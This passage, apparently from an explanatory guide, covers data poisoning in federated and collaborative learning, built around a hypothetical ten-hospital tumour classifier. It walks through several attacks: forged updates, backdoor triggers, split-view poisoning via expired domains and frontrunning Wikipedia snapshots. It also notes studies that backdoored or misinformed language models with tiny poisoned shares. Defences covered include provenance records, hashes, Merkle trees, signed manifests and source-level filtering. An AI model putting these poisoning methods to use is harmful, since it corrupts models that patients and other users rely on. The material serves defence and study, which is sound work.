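# Data lineage tracking and consensus checks against poisoned training data in collaborative learning

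## What is poisoned training data, and how does it enter shared training?

Collaborative learning means training one machine-learning model on data from several parties, who either copy their data into one place or keep it on their own systems and share only the results of their calculations. Poisoned data consists of training records that someone has deliberately inserted or altered to change how the trained model behaves. It can come from any party to the training or from an intruder in that party's systems. According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), the first known poisoning attack took place in 2006 and targeted a program that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms. Two kinds of defence apply particularly to collaborative learning. Lineage records log where each piece of data came from and every change made to it, while consensus checks accept or reject a record, training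 result or prediction based on how well it agrees with others.

In a hypothetical example, ten hospitals, H1 to H10, each hold 10,000 scans that their radiologists have labelled "tumour" or "clear". They want to train a shared classifier that reads new scans better than one trained by any single hospital. An attacker controls what H9 and H10 contribute. The other eight are honest, but at the start only the attacker knows which hospitals are compromised.

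### How a model learns from examples

The classifier is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. The pixels of a scan go in and a score for "tumour" comes out. For each labelled scan, the training program computes a loss, a number that is large when the score is far from the label and small when it is close. It then computes the gradient of the loss, a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. Moving every parameter a small step against its entry therefore lowers the loss:

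w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w stands for the parameters, ∇L(w) for the gradient of the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

A false label can reverse a training step, as in this example of a model with a single parameter, w. The prediction is w·x and the loss is (w·x − y)², where x is the input and y the label. If w starts at 0.5 and the training example is x = 2, y = 3, the prediction is 1, the loss is 4, and the gradient, 2x(w·x − y), is −8. With a learning rate of 0.05, w rises to 0.9 and the prediction to 1.8, which is nearer to 3. If someone changes only the label, to −1, the gradient becomes +8 and w falls to 0.1. The training program works correctly in both cases, but the label is its only information about the right answer.

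### One round of federated learning

In federated learning the participants keep their data and send updates to a server. An update is the change to the model's parameters that a participant computes from its own data in one round. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning*, set out the round, which goes like this:

1. The server chooses the participants for round t and sends them the current parameters, w(t).
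2. Each participant k trains on its own data, usually for many gradient steps, and arrives at its own version of the model.
3. It sends back the difference between its version and the one it received. This is its update, Δₖ.
4. The server averages the updates, weighting each by the participant's share of the data, and adds the result to the model: w(t+1) = w(t) + Σ (nₖ/n) Δₖ. Here nₖ is the number of records participant k has, and n is the total for everyone in the round.

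Then the next round begins. In a common variant, the participants send plain gradients and the server takes the gradient step itself. Large systems use only a fraction of their participants in each round, such as ten out of 100 in one experiment by Wei and colleagues, but ten hospitals can all take part in every round. Each hospital has a weight of one tenth because they hold equal amounts of data.

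A hospital with a weight of one tenth can have more than one tenth of the influence on the shared model, because it can send a much larger update than the others. Say each honest hospital sends +0.10 for one parameter. If all ten are honest, the parameter rises by 0.10. If H9 and H10 run the normal training on falsified labels and get −0.10 each, the average is +0.06, so the parameter still moves in the right direction, but more slowly. If H9 and H10 skip the training and send −1.40 each, the average is −0.20, which is twice the size of the change ten honest hospitals would have made and in the opposite direction.

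An attacker can also exploit the weights. The server never sees the scans, so unless it has some other check, it relies on the nₖ each hospital reports. If H10 claims 100,000 scans instead of 10,000, its weight rises from 10% to about 53%.

### Three arrangements, and what a defender can see in each

The simplest arrangement is to pool the data. With all 100,000 scans in one place, the operator can open any of them, check its label, compare it with similar scans from other hospitals, or train again without H9 and see what changes. *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2026), a survey that has not yet been peer reviewed, uses pooled training as its baseline for judging federated training, and lists dataset provenance, training logs and unified control as the evidence that may be available when data is pooled. However, pooling requires every hospital to hand over its patients' scans, which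 hospitals often cannot do.

With a federated server, the scans stay with the participants, so the defender can't see them. The server receives only ten updates per round, each a long list of numbers. An odd-looking update may come from an attack, or from a children's hospital whose scans differ from the others'. Such honest differences between participants' data are called heterogeneity, and they are the main reason bad updates are hard to spot. Updates also leak information. Wei and colleagues describe how someone who holds a participant's gradient can start from a dummy image and adjust it step by step until its gradient matches the stolen one, by which point the dummy resembles the private original. To prevent this, some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates, so it can't inspect them individually.

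A compromised server can also poison training. *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* notes that it can tamper with the averaging, change participants' weights, create diverging versions of the model or work with a hostile participant. In these cases, the server is carrying out the poisoning it would otherwise be best placed to catch.

Training among peers removes the server. Each hospital exchanges updates or whole models with some of the others and does its own averaging. This leaves no central operator to corrupt, but no one can watch the whole exchange from one place. H1 sees only what its neighbours send it. If H10 sends one update to H1 and a different one to H2, neither will notice unless they compare the updates they received. Privacy is also harder to protect, because a curious hospital now receives other hospitals' gradients directly and can try to reconstruct scans from them.

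### Poisoned data and forged updates

The attacker at H9 and H10 can alter some scans or labels and then train as usual. The attacker can also forge the update itself, by writing the numbers by hand or altering them after training, and send the result. Researchers usually call forging updates "model poisoning".

Forging an update is the more powerful method. Poisoned records do damage through the update they produce, so an attacker who controls the update can send the same one or a worse one. Wei and colleagues note that researchers therefore believe that model poisoning subsumes data poisoning in the federated setting. No plausible set of scans would have produced the −1.40 update in the example above.

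Poisoning H9's records takes much less access than forging an update, which requires control of H9's training software or its connection to the server. The attacker only needs a way into the records, and there are many. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists open datasets, web scraping and third-party data vendors as points of entry, and *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) adds insiders with access to the labelling. So H9 may itself be a victim. Its staff could run the correct software in good faith on records that a labelling contractor has altered, and the update they send would be a faithful result of training on bad data.

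An attacker can alter the label, the image or both. The crude method is to flip the label, so that a scan with a tumour is marked "clear". In a clean-label attack, the label stays correct and the attacker changes the pixels slightly, so that the network's internal representation of the scan is close to that of another scan the attacker wants misread. A radiologist who checks the poisoned scan against its label finds nothing wrong. These attacks typically need more poisoned examples to work, according to NIST, but they suit an attacker who can submit images and can't control how others label them. Most backdoor attacks change both the image and the label.

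### What the attacker wants

The least targeted poisoning attacks aim to reduce a model's overall accuracy. They are called availability attacks because they leave the model unfit for use. In an early example, attackers made a spam filter block legitimate mail by training it on "spam" filled with words that ordinary emails contain. Availability attacks also work in federated learning, but according to NIST they usually require control of a large percentage of the participants.

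A targeted attack aims to cause errors on chosen inputs, such as one patient's scan or every scan showing one rare type of tumour. In the notation of Wei and colleagues, the simplest version replaces a training example (x, y) with (x, y′), which keeps the scan but gives it the wrong label.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Here the replacement is (x + δ, y′), where δ is the trigger. The first attack of this kind on image classifiers, BadNets in 2017, pasted a small patch onto some training images and changed their labels to one target class; the classifier learned that the patch meant that class. At the hospitals it would go as follows. H9 and H10 each take 200 of their tumour scans, add a small white square in one corner and relabel them "clear". That is 400 records out of 100,000, or 0.4%. If the attack succeeds, the finished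 classifier reads ordinary scans properly and calls almost anything with a white square "clear". (For large language models the share can be far smaller: 250 files among millions were enough in an experiment that ScienceAlert's *'Poisoned' AI Could Be The Future of Digital Security Risks* describes.)

Most backdoors fade during federated training. NIST reports that this happens when the compromised participants do not take part regularly, because updates from honest participants gradually overwrite the backdoor. An attacker can make a backdoor more durable by placing it in parameters that the other participants' training hardly uses.

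### Why ordinary test accuracy misses most of this

People usually check a classifier by holding back some labelled scans from training and counting how many it gets right. Suppose the hospitals hold back 10,000 clean scans, 50 of which show a rare tumour. The attacker privately keeps another 100 tumour scans with the white square. The figures below are invented, but they show the pattern to expect from successful attacks.

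| Model | Ordinary test (10,000 scans) | Rare tumours among them (50) | Tumour scans with white square (100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 9,500 correct | 45 correct | 95 correct |
| General loss of accuracy | 7,000 correct | 33 correct | 70 correct |
| Targeted at the rare tumour | 9,455 correct | 0 correct | 95 correct |
| Backdoor | 9,500 correct | 45 correct | 0 correct |

Anyone would notice the fall to 7,000, and NIST says that routine performance metrics usually expose availability attacks. The targeted attack lowers accuracy by less than half a percentage point, which a team could easily attribute to an unlucky training run, even though the model now misses every case of the rare tumour. The hospitals would catch it if they broke the results down by tumour type, but someone has to think of that breakdown first. An attack on one patient may not show up in any breakdown. The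 backdoor doesn't lower measured accuracy, because no scan in the ordinary test has a white square on it.

A model can learn something false and keep its general skill. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a deep network having enough parameters to memorise a few unusual samples without doing noticeably worse on the rest. In a study outside image classification, summarised by ScienceAlert, researchers replaced 0.001% of the text in a language model's training set with medical misinformation. The resulting models made more harmful medical errors with no matching fall in their test scores.

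### Has it happened outside the laboratory?

Poisoning has happened in practice, but neither NIST's list of real incidents nor the cases that Hershkovitz collects include an attack on federated or peer-to-peer training. The best-documented incidents involved services that kept training on whatever the public sent them.

The most famous case is Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Users fed it racist and inflammatory messages, and within 16 hours it was posting Holocaust denial. Microsoft took it down and blamed a coordinated attack by a subset of people. As Hershkovitz points out, Microsoft never disclosed the technical weakness, so it is hard to know how much of Tay's behaviour came from learning in the sense used above. Two less famous cases on NIST's list fit the definition better. In one, at about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail in attempts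 to retrain its spam filter so that later malicious mail would get through. In the other, someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a popular virus-sharing platform, which led the VirusTotal threat-intelligence service to misclassify that family.

Other reported cases are weaker evidence than they sound. Hershkovitz lists as a real-world case an attack on a model for dosing warfarin, a blood thinner, that changed the dose for 75% of patients by 93% on average. That was a controlled experiment on a research dataset, and no patient received a wrong dose. The same list includes the poisoning of Wikipedia snapshots and web image collections, which was also a demonstration by researchers. The Pravda network, a Russian-linked group of more than 180 fake news sites, is a real operation, with over 1,900 links planted across 44 language editions of Wikipedia.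 Hershkovitz concludes that it has poisoned the training data of commercial chatbots, but the evidence given is only the links and the chatbots' failure to warn users about the network's content. This doesn't show whether the chatbots learned the content in training or looked it up on the web when answering. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* covers activists who urge people to corrupt web data, but documents no model that has got worse as a result.

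The lack of a reported case in collaborative learning offers little reassurance. NIST attributes the rarity of real poisoning to the difficulty of gaining control over someone else's training process, but this doesn't apply to the ten hospitals, because collaborative learning gives every participant some of that control by design. A successful targeted attack or backdoor in a federated system could also easily go unreported, because it would leave test scores unchanged and the raw data would stay hidden. The evidence on how well attacks and defences work in collaborative learning therefore comes from experiments and theorems.

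### Where did it come from, and do the others agree?

Suppose one of H9's scans shows a tumour but is labelled "clear". A good lineage record would show which machine at H9 produced the scan and on what day, which account entered the label, and whether anyone changed it afterwards. Every entry can be accurate even though the label is false, because the person using the account may have lied or made a mistake. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) gives the same caveat about cryptographically secured provenance metadata, which provides context about a piece of content but cannot by itself establish that the content is true. A consensus check might compare H9's label with the reading of a model trained by the other hospitals, or H9's update with their updates, and treat a large disagreement as grounds for rejection. But if the eight honest hospitals all bought their labelling software from one supplier,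 they may share its errors and outvote a ninth that is right. A hospital that is the only one to treat a rare disease will also disagree with the others on the cases it understands better than they do. Even with a complete log and a unanimous vote, the hospitals would still need a biopsy or a follow-up scan to find out whether the patient has a tumour.

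## What does a lineage record contain, and what can it prove?

For an investigator who has never visited H9 to follow one scan all the way to the finished model, its lineage record needs these fields:

- **Source:** the hospital and the machine that produced the scan.
- **Time:** when the machine produced it, and when someone entered it in the record.
- **Collector:** the person or account that added the scan to the dataset.
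- **Licence:** the terms on which others may use it, such as the patient's consent to research.
- **Transformations:** every crop, resize or change of label, with the version of the code or the account responsible.
- **Training run:** each run that used the scan, and the model that came out of it.

The last field is of little use if it contains only "run 12", because nobody can examine or repeat a run from its number. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists what to record about a run, including the dataset versions and the rule for sampling from them, the training scripts, the exact software libraries, the settings and random seeds, the type of processor, the start and end times, and fingerprints of the training log and the finished model. The paper is about language models, but the list fits a tumour classifier equally well.

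### One scan as a graph

A good record never overwrites an entry. When someone crops or resizes an item and keeps the result, the guidance that NSA published in May 2025 with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and three allied governments calls for a new entry that documents the change. Each new entry points back to the one before it, so the history of a scan forms a graph. This is scan 417 at H9:

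```
A original scan --> B cropped scan ----------------+
       |                                           +--> E dataset v3 --> F run 12 --> G model
       +--> C label "tumour" --> D label "clear" --+
```

Entry B contains a pointer to A and the version number of the cropping program. Entry D contains a pointer to C, the account of a labelling contractor and a time, 02:14 on a Sunday. An investigator who distrusts the model can trace back from G to D and find that the contractor changed "tumour" to "clear" at that time. They can also trace forward from D to find every other run that used the changed label. If the contractor had overwritten C instead, the record would show a scan labelled "clear" with no sign of the change.

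### Hashes and signatures

A plain log on H9's server proves little, because anyone who controls the server can edit the log. Cryptography can make such edits detectable, though it can't prevent them.

The cryptographic hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one pixel of a scan gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash. Someone who kept only the hash of a scan can therefore tell years later whether a file is an exact copy of it.

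Publishing the hash of a very short record can reveal the record. If H9 published the hash of a label alone, anyone could hash the words "tumour" and "clear" and see which one matched. To prevent this, H9 can add a long random number, called a nonce, to the record before hashing it, and keep the nonce secret until it reveals the record. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which proposes a way to price training data, uses nonces for this purpose.

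A hash alone doesn't identify who made it, so an intruder can replace both the scan and its published hash without leaving a mismatch. A digital signature prevents this. H9 creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes. Its software combines the private key with a record's hash to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature belongs to that key and that exact record. A certificate authority vouches that the public key is H9's. The NSA recommends signature methods that would also withstand attacks by a quantum computer, and wants anyone who revises the data to sign the revision personally.

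Newer tools try to make signing keys less of a nuisance to manage. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on signing datasets and models, describes how the signing service Sigstore checks the signer's identity through an online login and records the identity and the signature in a public log.

### How three hashes prove that a record belongs to a set of eight

H9 could sign its 10,000 records one at a time. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, allows it to sign once for all of them. With eight records it works like this, where H is the hash function:

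1. Hash each record, which gives h1 to h8. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), which builds such a tree for a sound dataset, each of these hashes covers the record's identifier, its label and its files, so flipping one label changes the hash.
2. Hash the results in pairs: h12 = H(h1, h2), and likewise h34, h56 and h78.
3. Hash those in pairs: h1234 = H(h12, h34) and h5678 = H(h56, h78).
4. Hash the last two: root = H(h1234, h5678).

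H9 signs the root and publishes it. Later, H1 receives record 3 and wants proof that it belongs to the set H9 signed. H9 sends h4, h12 and h5678. H1 hashes record 3 to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34 to get h1234, and combines that with h5678. If the result equals the signed root, record 3 was in the set. An altered record would give a different h3, and the forger would have to find two inputs with the same hash to reach the same root.

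The proof grows slowly because each extra hash doubles the number of records the tree can hold. A proof for one of H9's 10,000 records needs 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, and H1 never sees the other 9,999 scans.

### Append-only logs

H9 could still alter some records next month, build a new tree, sign its root and claim it was the original. The hospitals can prevent this by requiring every root to go into an append-only log. In the simplest version, each entry includes the hash of the previous entry. Altering an old entry changes its hash, which then no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, so the forger has to rewrite every later entry too. Anyone who recorded the latest hash before the rewrite will see that it has changed.

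Whoever runs the log could still show H1 and H2 different versions, so the hospitals also need to compare their latest hashes with one another.

### A design that checks everything before training

Stokes, England and Kane (2021), in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, put these parts together at Microsoft Research. Their system, VAMP, is adapted from one for authenticating photographs and video. Every dataset, piece of software and model gets a manifest, a small file with an identifier, the address of the master copy, the format, a copyright notice and hashes of the contents. The manifest also contains the identifiers of the manifests of whatever the object derives from, which are the arrows in the graph of scan 417. The process runs as follows:

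1. The dataset's creator writes and signs manifests for the training and validation data. The hashes cover the labels as well as the images.
2. The training code, its software packages and the containers they run in get signed manifests too.
3. The team that will train the model verifies the signature on each manifest, recomputes the hashes from the files it has and compares them.
4. Training starts only after this validation succeeds.
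5. The team signs a manifest for the finished model, with pointers back to the data and software.
6. Whoever uses the model checks it against its manifest before running it.

For a large dataset, the manifest can hold one hash per chunk. It can also hold one per minibatch, the small group of records that a training program uses for one step. The program can then check the data again while it trains, but a different minibatch size needs a different list of hashes, and people often settle the size only after some experimenting.

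VAMP also enters each manifest, or its hash, in a ledger that several machines maintain together. One reason, according to Stokes and colleagues, is that the ledger preserves the order in which objects arrived, whereas the date on a signature comes from the signer's own clock, which an attacker can set to any time.

A single mismatch prevents the run from starting. If a training database fails its certificate check, NSA advises aborting the training and then auditing the whole database for changes.

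VAMP protects data only after the publisher computes the hashes. It would stop an intruder who changed H9's labels between export and training, but not a contractor who changed them the week before export. Stokes and colleagues also assume that the operating systems, the ledger and the certificate authorities are secure, and they claim only to mitigate one class of data poisoning. They built a working web service but report no experiment in which anyone tries to get poisoned data through it.

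The link from dataset to model is the hardest one to prove. A team can falsely state that run 12 used dataset version 3, and every signature will still be valid. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* acknowledges that its own ledger establishes the integrity of the records but not the correctness of the training. A method called Proof-of-Learning tries to verify the training itself. The trainer saves intermediate versions of the model along with the data used between them, and a checker repeats some of those stretches to see whether the results match. According to *SciCheck* (2026), later researchers found ways to construct logs that pass this check with less computation than honest training requires. For now, the hospitals mostly have to trust whoever runs the training program or rerun part of it themselves.

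### Split-view poisoning

The best measurements of what hashes can and can't stop come from datasets collected from the web. Many image datasets are too large or too legally awkward to distribute as files, so their maintainers publish an index that lists a web address and caption for each image, and users download the images themselves. The content at an address can change even though the index stays the same.

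*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can cheaply poison a dataset by buying expired domains. When a domain's owner stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and serve a new image at the old address. The person training a model then gets a different picture from the one the dataset's maintainer saw, which is called split-view poisoning. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images. The share an attacker could control with $1,000 in 2023 ranged from at least 0.01% for some of the newest datasets to at least 0.61% for FaceScrub, a collection of faces from 2014. Older datasets are more exposed, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so on the day it came out, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains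 that could be bought for under $1,000.

Poisoning such small shares of a dataset is enough for an attack to work. The researchers replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. Because the attacker in this scenario can't edit captions, the researchers picked images whose captions already suited the attack. The trained model misclassified the chosen target image in 60% of cases. When the aim was to make a safety filter flag a particular image as indecent, the attack worked more than 90% of the time.

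The researchers also bought some expired domains, served only error messages from them, and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. They looked for signs that someone had already poisoned a dataset this way and found none. The one suspicious domain in Conceptual Captions 3M, a 2018 dataset, belonged to a speculator who used it to show advertisements.

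A hash check stops this attack completely. The maintainer adds each image's hash to the index, and the download program discards any image that doesn't match. But the check can also discard images that changed for harmless reasons. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. The check would discard the other 1.8 million, or 62% of what was still available. Since the search for attackers had found only that speculator, nearly all of these were probably honest changes, such as a website resizing its pictures or saving them in another format. Florian Tramèr, one of the researchers, told IEEE Spectrum that in some datasets about half the images no longer match after a year.

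Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes to an image and would discard less, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that keeps the original's perceptual hash. Exact matching has the same problem with text as with images. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) notes that small differences in wording give entirely different hashes even when the meaning is the same, and suggests that cryptographic methods may suit metadata and timestamps better than the text itself.

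The hospitals could have this problem too. If H4 moves its archive to a new compression format, all 10,000 of its hashes will fail, though no radiologist could see any difference. H4 can fix this by signing a new entry for each converted scan, with a pointer to the old entry, but the web has no custodian to explain why a picture changed.

Hashes also have to cover the data an attacker could change, and someone has to check them. One release of the LAION-5B dataset came with hashes of the web addresses and captions, which can't be used to detect a changed image. The face datasets FaceScrub and PubFig did include image hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that nearly all the download scripts people used ignored them. After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six datasets began to include image hashes. The researchers also gave the most popular download program an option to verify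 the hashes.

### Frontrunning

Wikipedia is vulnerable to a different attack, called frontrunning. Developers train models on its snapshots, which for the English edition begin on the 1st and 20th of each month. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot keeps whatever was on the page when the snapshot program reached it. An attacker who edits a page just before that moment gets the edit into the snapshot, even if someone reverts it shortly afterwards.

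The timing is predictable because the program works through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace. For article i, Carlini and colleagues estimate

tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev)

where t₀ is the start of the current snapshot and the terms marked "prev" are the corresponding times from the previous one. They reckon that this puts an attacker within an hour of the true time on average, and about 32% of reversions take longer than an hour. From these figures they calculate that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. For other languages the figure runs from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. These are calculations from past edit histories, and no one changed any pages to test them. Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans would keep a real attacker well below such rates, but the attacker needs far less than 6.5%.

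A hash can't reveal a malicious edit made before Wikipedia takes a snapshot, because Wikipedia would compute the hash from the poisoned text and every later download would match it. Wikipedia could instead make attackers keep their edits in place for longer. If the snapshot program visited articles in random order over 24 hours, about 90% would be safe from a single malicious edit, given that editors take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits reverted from 50% to 90%. Random ordering protects less well against someone who uses many accounts to keep restoring the edit, and neither method catches an edit that looks fine to a moderator.

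Something similar could happen at H9 without a web page. If the hospital exports its dataset on the first of every month, a contractor can change labels the evening before. Staff may correct them two days later, but that month's signed tree will still contain the false labels.

### What agencies ask for, and what the law requires

NSA's guidance adopts these defences. It recommends that curators publish a hash for each item and periodically download their own datasets again to look for changes, and that users discard whatever fails the check. It advises collectors such as Wikipedia to randomise their snapshots or freeze edits long enough for review. Pages crawled from the open web have no trusted original to hash, so the guidance relies instead on agreement between websites. It also recommends a signed, append-only database of where data came from, and a formal certificate from suppliers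 that their data contains nothing known to be compromised.

An append-only database conflicts with deletion, which the guidance partly acknowledges by noting that users may need to delete old material. The conflict is more serious for hospitals because a patient may withdraw consent. Hospitals can avoid it by keeping only hashes in the permanent log and storing the scans elsewhere. If H9 deletes a scan and its nonce, the remaining hash reveals nothing about the patient.

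The guidance is advisory, and so are most record formats in use in October 2026. The most detailed formats for a training run are signed attestations. Tan and colleagues propose that a team sign a list of facts about a run and bind it to the hash of the finished model, so that nobody can attach the list to another file. A checkpoint would then admit the model, block it, or quarantine it if the evidence is incomplete. Their four-page position paper includes a plan for testing the checkpoint but no results.

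A software bill of materials is an ingredient list for a program. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a version for AI systems. It includes the author's signature, a timestamp, a hash of the model, and the earlier models it derives from. According to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), it also covers the provenance and sensitivity of datasets. The G7 group states that its list is not mandatory and supplements the ordinary software list. CISA and its partners revised the ordinary list in July, adding the author's signature, component hashes and licences, among other things (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). An ingredient list can help a hospital find which products contain a compromised dataset, but it would normally have one entry for H9's dataset and none for individual scans such as scan 417.

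Content credentials are signed metadata that stay with an individual file, such as an image, and record its origin and edits, much like entries A and B in the graph. The NSA recommends them for media.

The EU's AI Act does require a company to publish a summary of the training content before it places a general-purpose AI model on the European market. The European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) begins with the provider, the model, and the types and overall size of the data. The summaries are meant to let people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), a preprint from researchers at Trinity College Dublin and the Mozilla Foundation, offers a way to grade them. Nobody could use such a summary to trace a poisoned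 record, and the duty doesn't apply to the ten hospitals anyway, because a tumour classifier is not a general-purpose model.

### A valid signature on a false label

Suppose the hospitals adopt all of it, and the contractor relabels scan 417, which does show a tumour. H9's software writes entry D and signs it with H9's key. That night it builds the hash tree, signs the root and adds it to the log. When training begins, the signature is valid, the hashes match and the proof of membership leads to the right root, so the model is trained on a false label.

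None of these checks compares the label with the scan, and Tan and colleagues add that integrity checks alone cannot rule out a backdoor in a finished model. The signature proves that someone used H9's key to sign this label for this scan, but not that H9 intended it, since a thief with a copy of the key could produce equally valid signatures. However, H9 can no longer replace the label without detection or claim that it came from H3.

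## How can knowing each record's source expose poison before deployment?

A lineage record shows which hospital and account a label came from, even when the label is false. This is useful before deployment because poison tends to cluster in a few sources. An attacker who controls H9 and H10 can alter any of their 20,000 scans but none of the other 80,000. If the hospitals pool their scans, the pool's operator can therefore test a whole source at a time.

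### Training with and without each source

At IBM Research, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, proposed what they believed to be the first filter to use lineage records in this way. Until then, people had mostly used such records to find out who was responsible after a poisoned model had already done harm. The filter works as follows:

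1. Choose a field in the lineage record, such as the hospital, device, firmware version or user account, and group the records by its value.
2. Train one model on all the groups, and another on all but one of them.
3. Compare the accuracy of the two models on a trusted set, which consists of records whose labels someone has verified.
4. If the model trained without the group does better, drop that group permanently.
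5. Do the same for each of the remaining groups.

In an invented example, the attacker has flipped the labels of 5,000 scans at each of H9 and H10, and the operator has a trusted set of 1,000 scans with biopsy-confirmed labels. A model trained on all ten hospitals classifies 900 of the 1,000 correctly. A model trained without H1 classifies 897 correctly, so the operator keeps H1, and the results for H2 to H8 are similar. Removing H9 raises the number to 921, so the operator drops H9. Removing H10 as well raises it to 948, so the operator drops H10 too. The test takes 11 training runs, since the model trained without H9 becomes the baseline for testing H10.

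An older method called Reject on Negative Impact (RONI) applies a similar test to single records and ignores their source. It needs at least one training run per record, or at least 100,000 runs for the hospitals. The effect it measures is also much smaller, because one false label among 100,000 hardly changes the model, whereas removing 5,000 false labels together changes it noticeably.

### How well the filter did in experiments

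Baracaldo and colleagues simulated a network of devices that each sent records to a central training program. The model was a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes. In one attack, the compromised devices flipped the labels of genuine records and moved their features closer to the other class. The table shows some of the accuracies, in per cent, on clean test data. "Perfect detection" means training on the honest records alone, and the RONI column is for an improved version of that method.

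| Records per device | Devices compromised | Perfect detection | No defence | Grouped by device | RONI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 20% | 90.5 | 50.1 | 75.4 | 50.6 |
| 50 | 10% | 93.1 | 85.8 | 83.4 | 89.0 |
| 50 | 20% | 93.0 | 62.1 | 72.8 | 65.9 |
| 70 | 20% | 93.0 | 67.6 | 79.2 | 72.8 |

With a fifth of the devices compromised, as at the hospitals, grouping recovered a good part of the lost accuracy and did better than RONI. But it never came close to perfect detection in these rows, and with 50 records per device and 10% compromised it did worse than no defence. Baracaldo and colleagues warn that wrongly dropping an honest group can be very harmful, so group sizes need to be chosen carefully.

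The filter also needs enough trusted data. With ten honest devices, two compromised ones and 200 poisoned records, it needed at least 120 trusted records to improve on no defence, and about 280 to get close to perfect detection. In another experiment, the model had to tell handwritten 4s from 0s, and the attacker used the gradient to find the most damaging records to add. With 150 trusted records, the filter did nearly as well as perfect detection. However, there were only 120 training records, so a team in that position could have trained on the trusted ones instead.

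These tests favour the filter because compromised devices sent only poison and the attacker wanted to lower overall accuracy. Neither is true of the white-square backdoor. Dropping H9 would discard 9,800 good scans along with the 200 poisoned ones and, as in the ordinary test, wouldn't raise the measured accuracy, so the operator would probably keep H9.

### How large an improvement should count as suspicious?

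Removing an honest hospital's records can also raise accuracy slightly by chance. In *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, a follow-up to the 2017 paper, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues therefore measure how much accuracy changes when they remove data known to be good. They take one group's worth of records from the trusted set, train with and without them, and repeat this 20 times. They then drop a real group only if removing it improves accuracy by more than the average change in these trials plus one standard deviation.

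This threshold allows a fair number of false alarms. If changes due to chance follow a bell curve, about 16% of honest groups will exceed it, or one or two of the eight honest hospitals. A stricter threshold would flag fewer honest hospitals but miss more poison. Calibration also requires a lot of trusted data for large groups, since matching one hospital takes 10,000 verified scans and the operator needs more to measure accuracy.

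The follow-up reports that, with calibration and 300 trusted records, the filter still helped when 70% of the devices were compromised. In the 2017 experiment, which used the same number of records per device, the filter gave no benefit when 50% or more of the devices were compromised.

### When no data can be trusted

When the operator has no verified scans, Baracaldo and colleagues split each source's records at random into a training half and an evaluation half. To test H9, the operator trains one model with H9's training half and one without it, and compares them on the evaluation halves of the other nine hospitals. The operator must leave out H9's own evaluation half because its false labels would count against the better model.

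In a small simulation in the 2017 paper, poison from one source moved the boundary between two classes from its correct position at 0 to 2.84. Removing that source from the training data brought the boundary back to −0.20, but measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78% because the corrected model disagreed with the source's false labels, which were still in the evaluation data. Removing the source from both the training and evaluation data raised measured accuracy from 82% to 93%. RONI can't make this correction because, without source labels, it can't link a poisoned training record to the poisoned evaluation records that make removing it appear to reduce accuracy.

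The 2017 paper tested this variant only in the simulation. In the follow-up's test on handwritten digits, the variant improved the model when less than 25% of the data was poisoned, but at 25% it did no better than no defence. The hospitals, at 20%, would be close to that limit.

Two compromised sources can also protect each other. Suppose H9's false labels shift the boundary, and H10 submits false labels for cases that lie between the true boundary and the shifted one. When the operator removes H9, the boundary moves back towards the truth, and the model's predictions no longer match H10's labels. In a simulation of this attack by Baracaldo and colleagues, removing the poisoned source lowered measured accuracy from 89% to 78%, so the filter would have kept it. H10 can also place its records so that an honest hospital looks poisoned. In both attacks, H10's records still look like poison when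 the operator tests H10. The researchers therefore recommend retesting every remaining source each time the filter drops one. The number of training runs then grows with the square of the number of sources, which is manageable for ten hospitals but not for ten thousand devices.

### When the grouping field is forged or irrelevant

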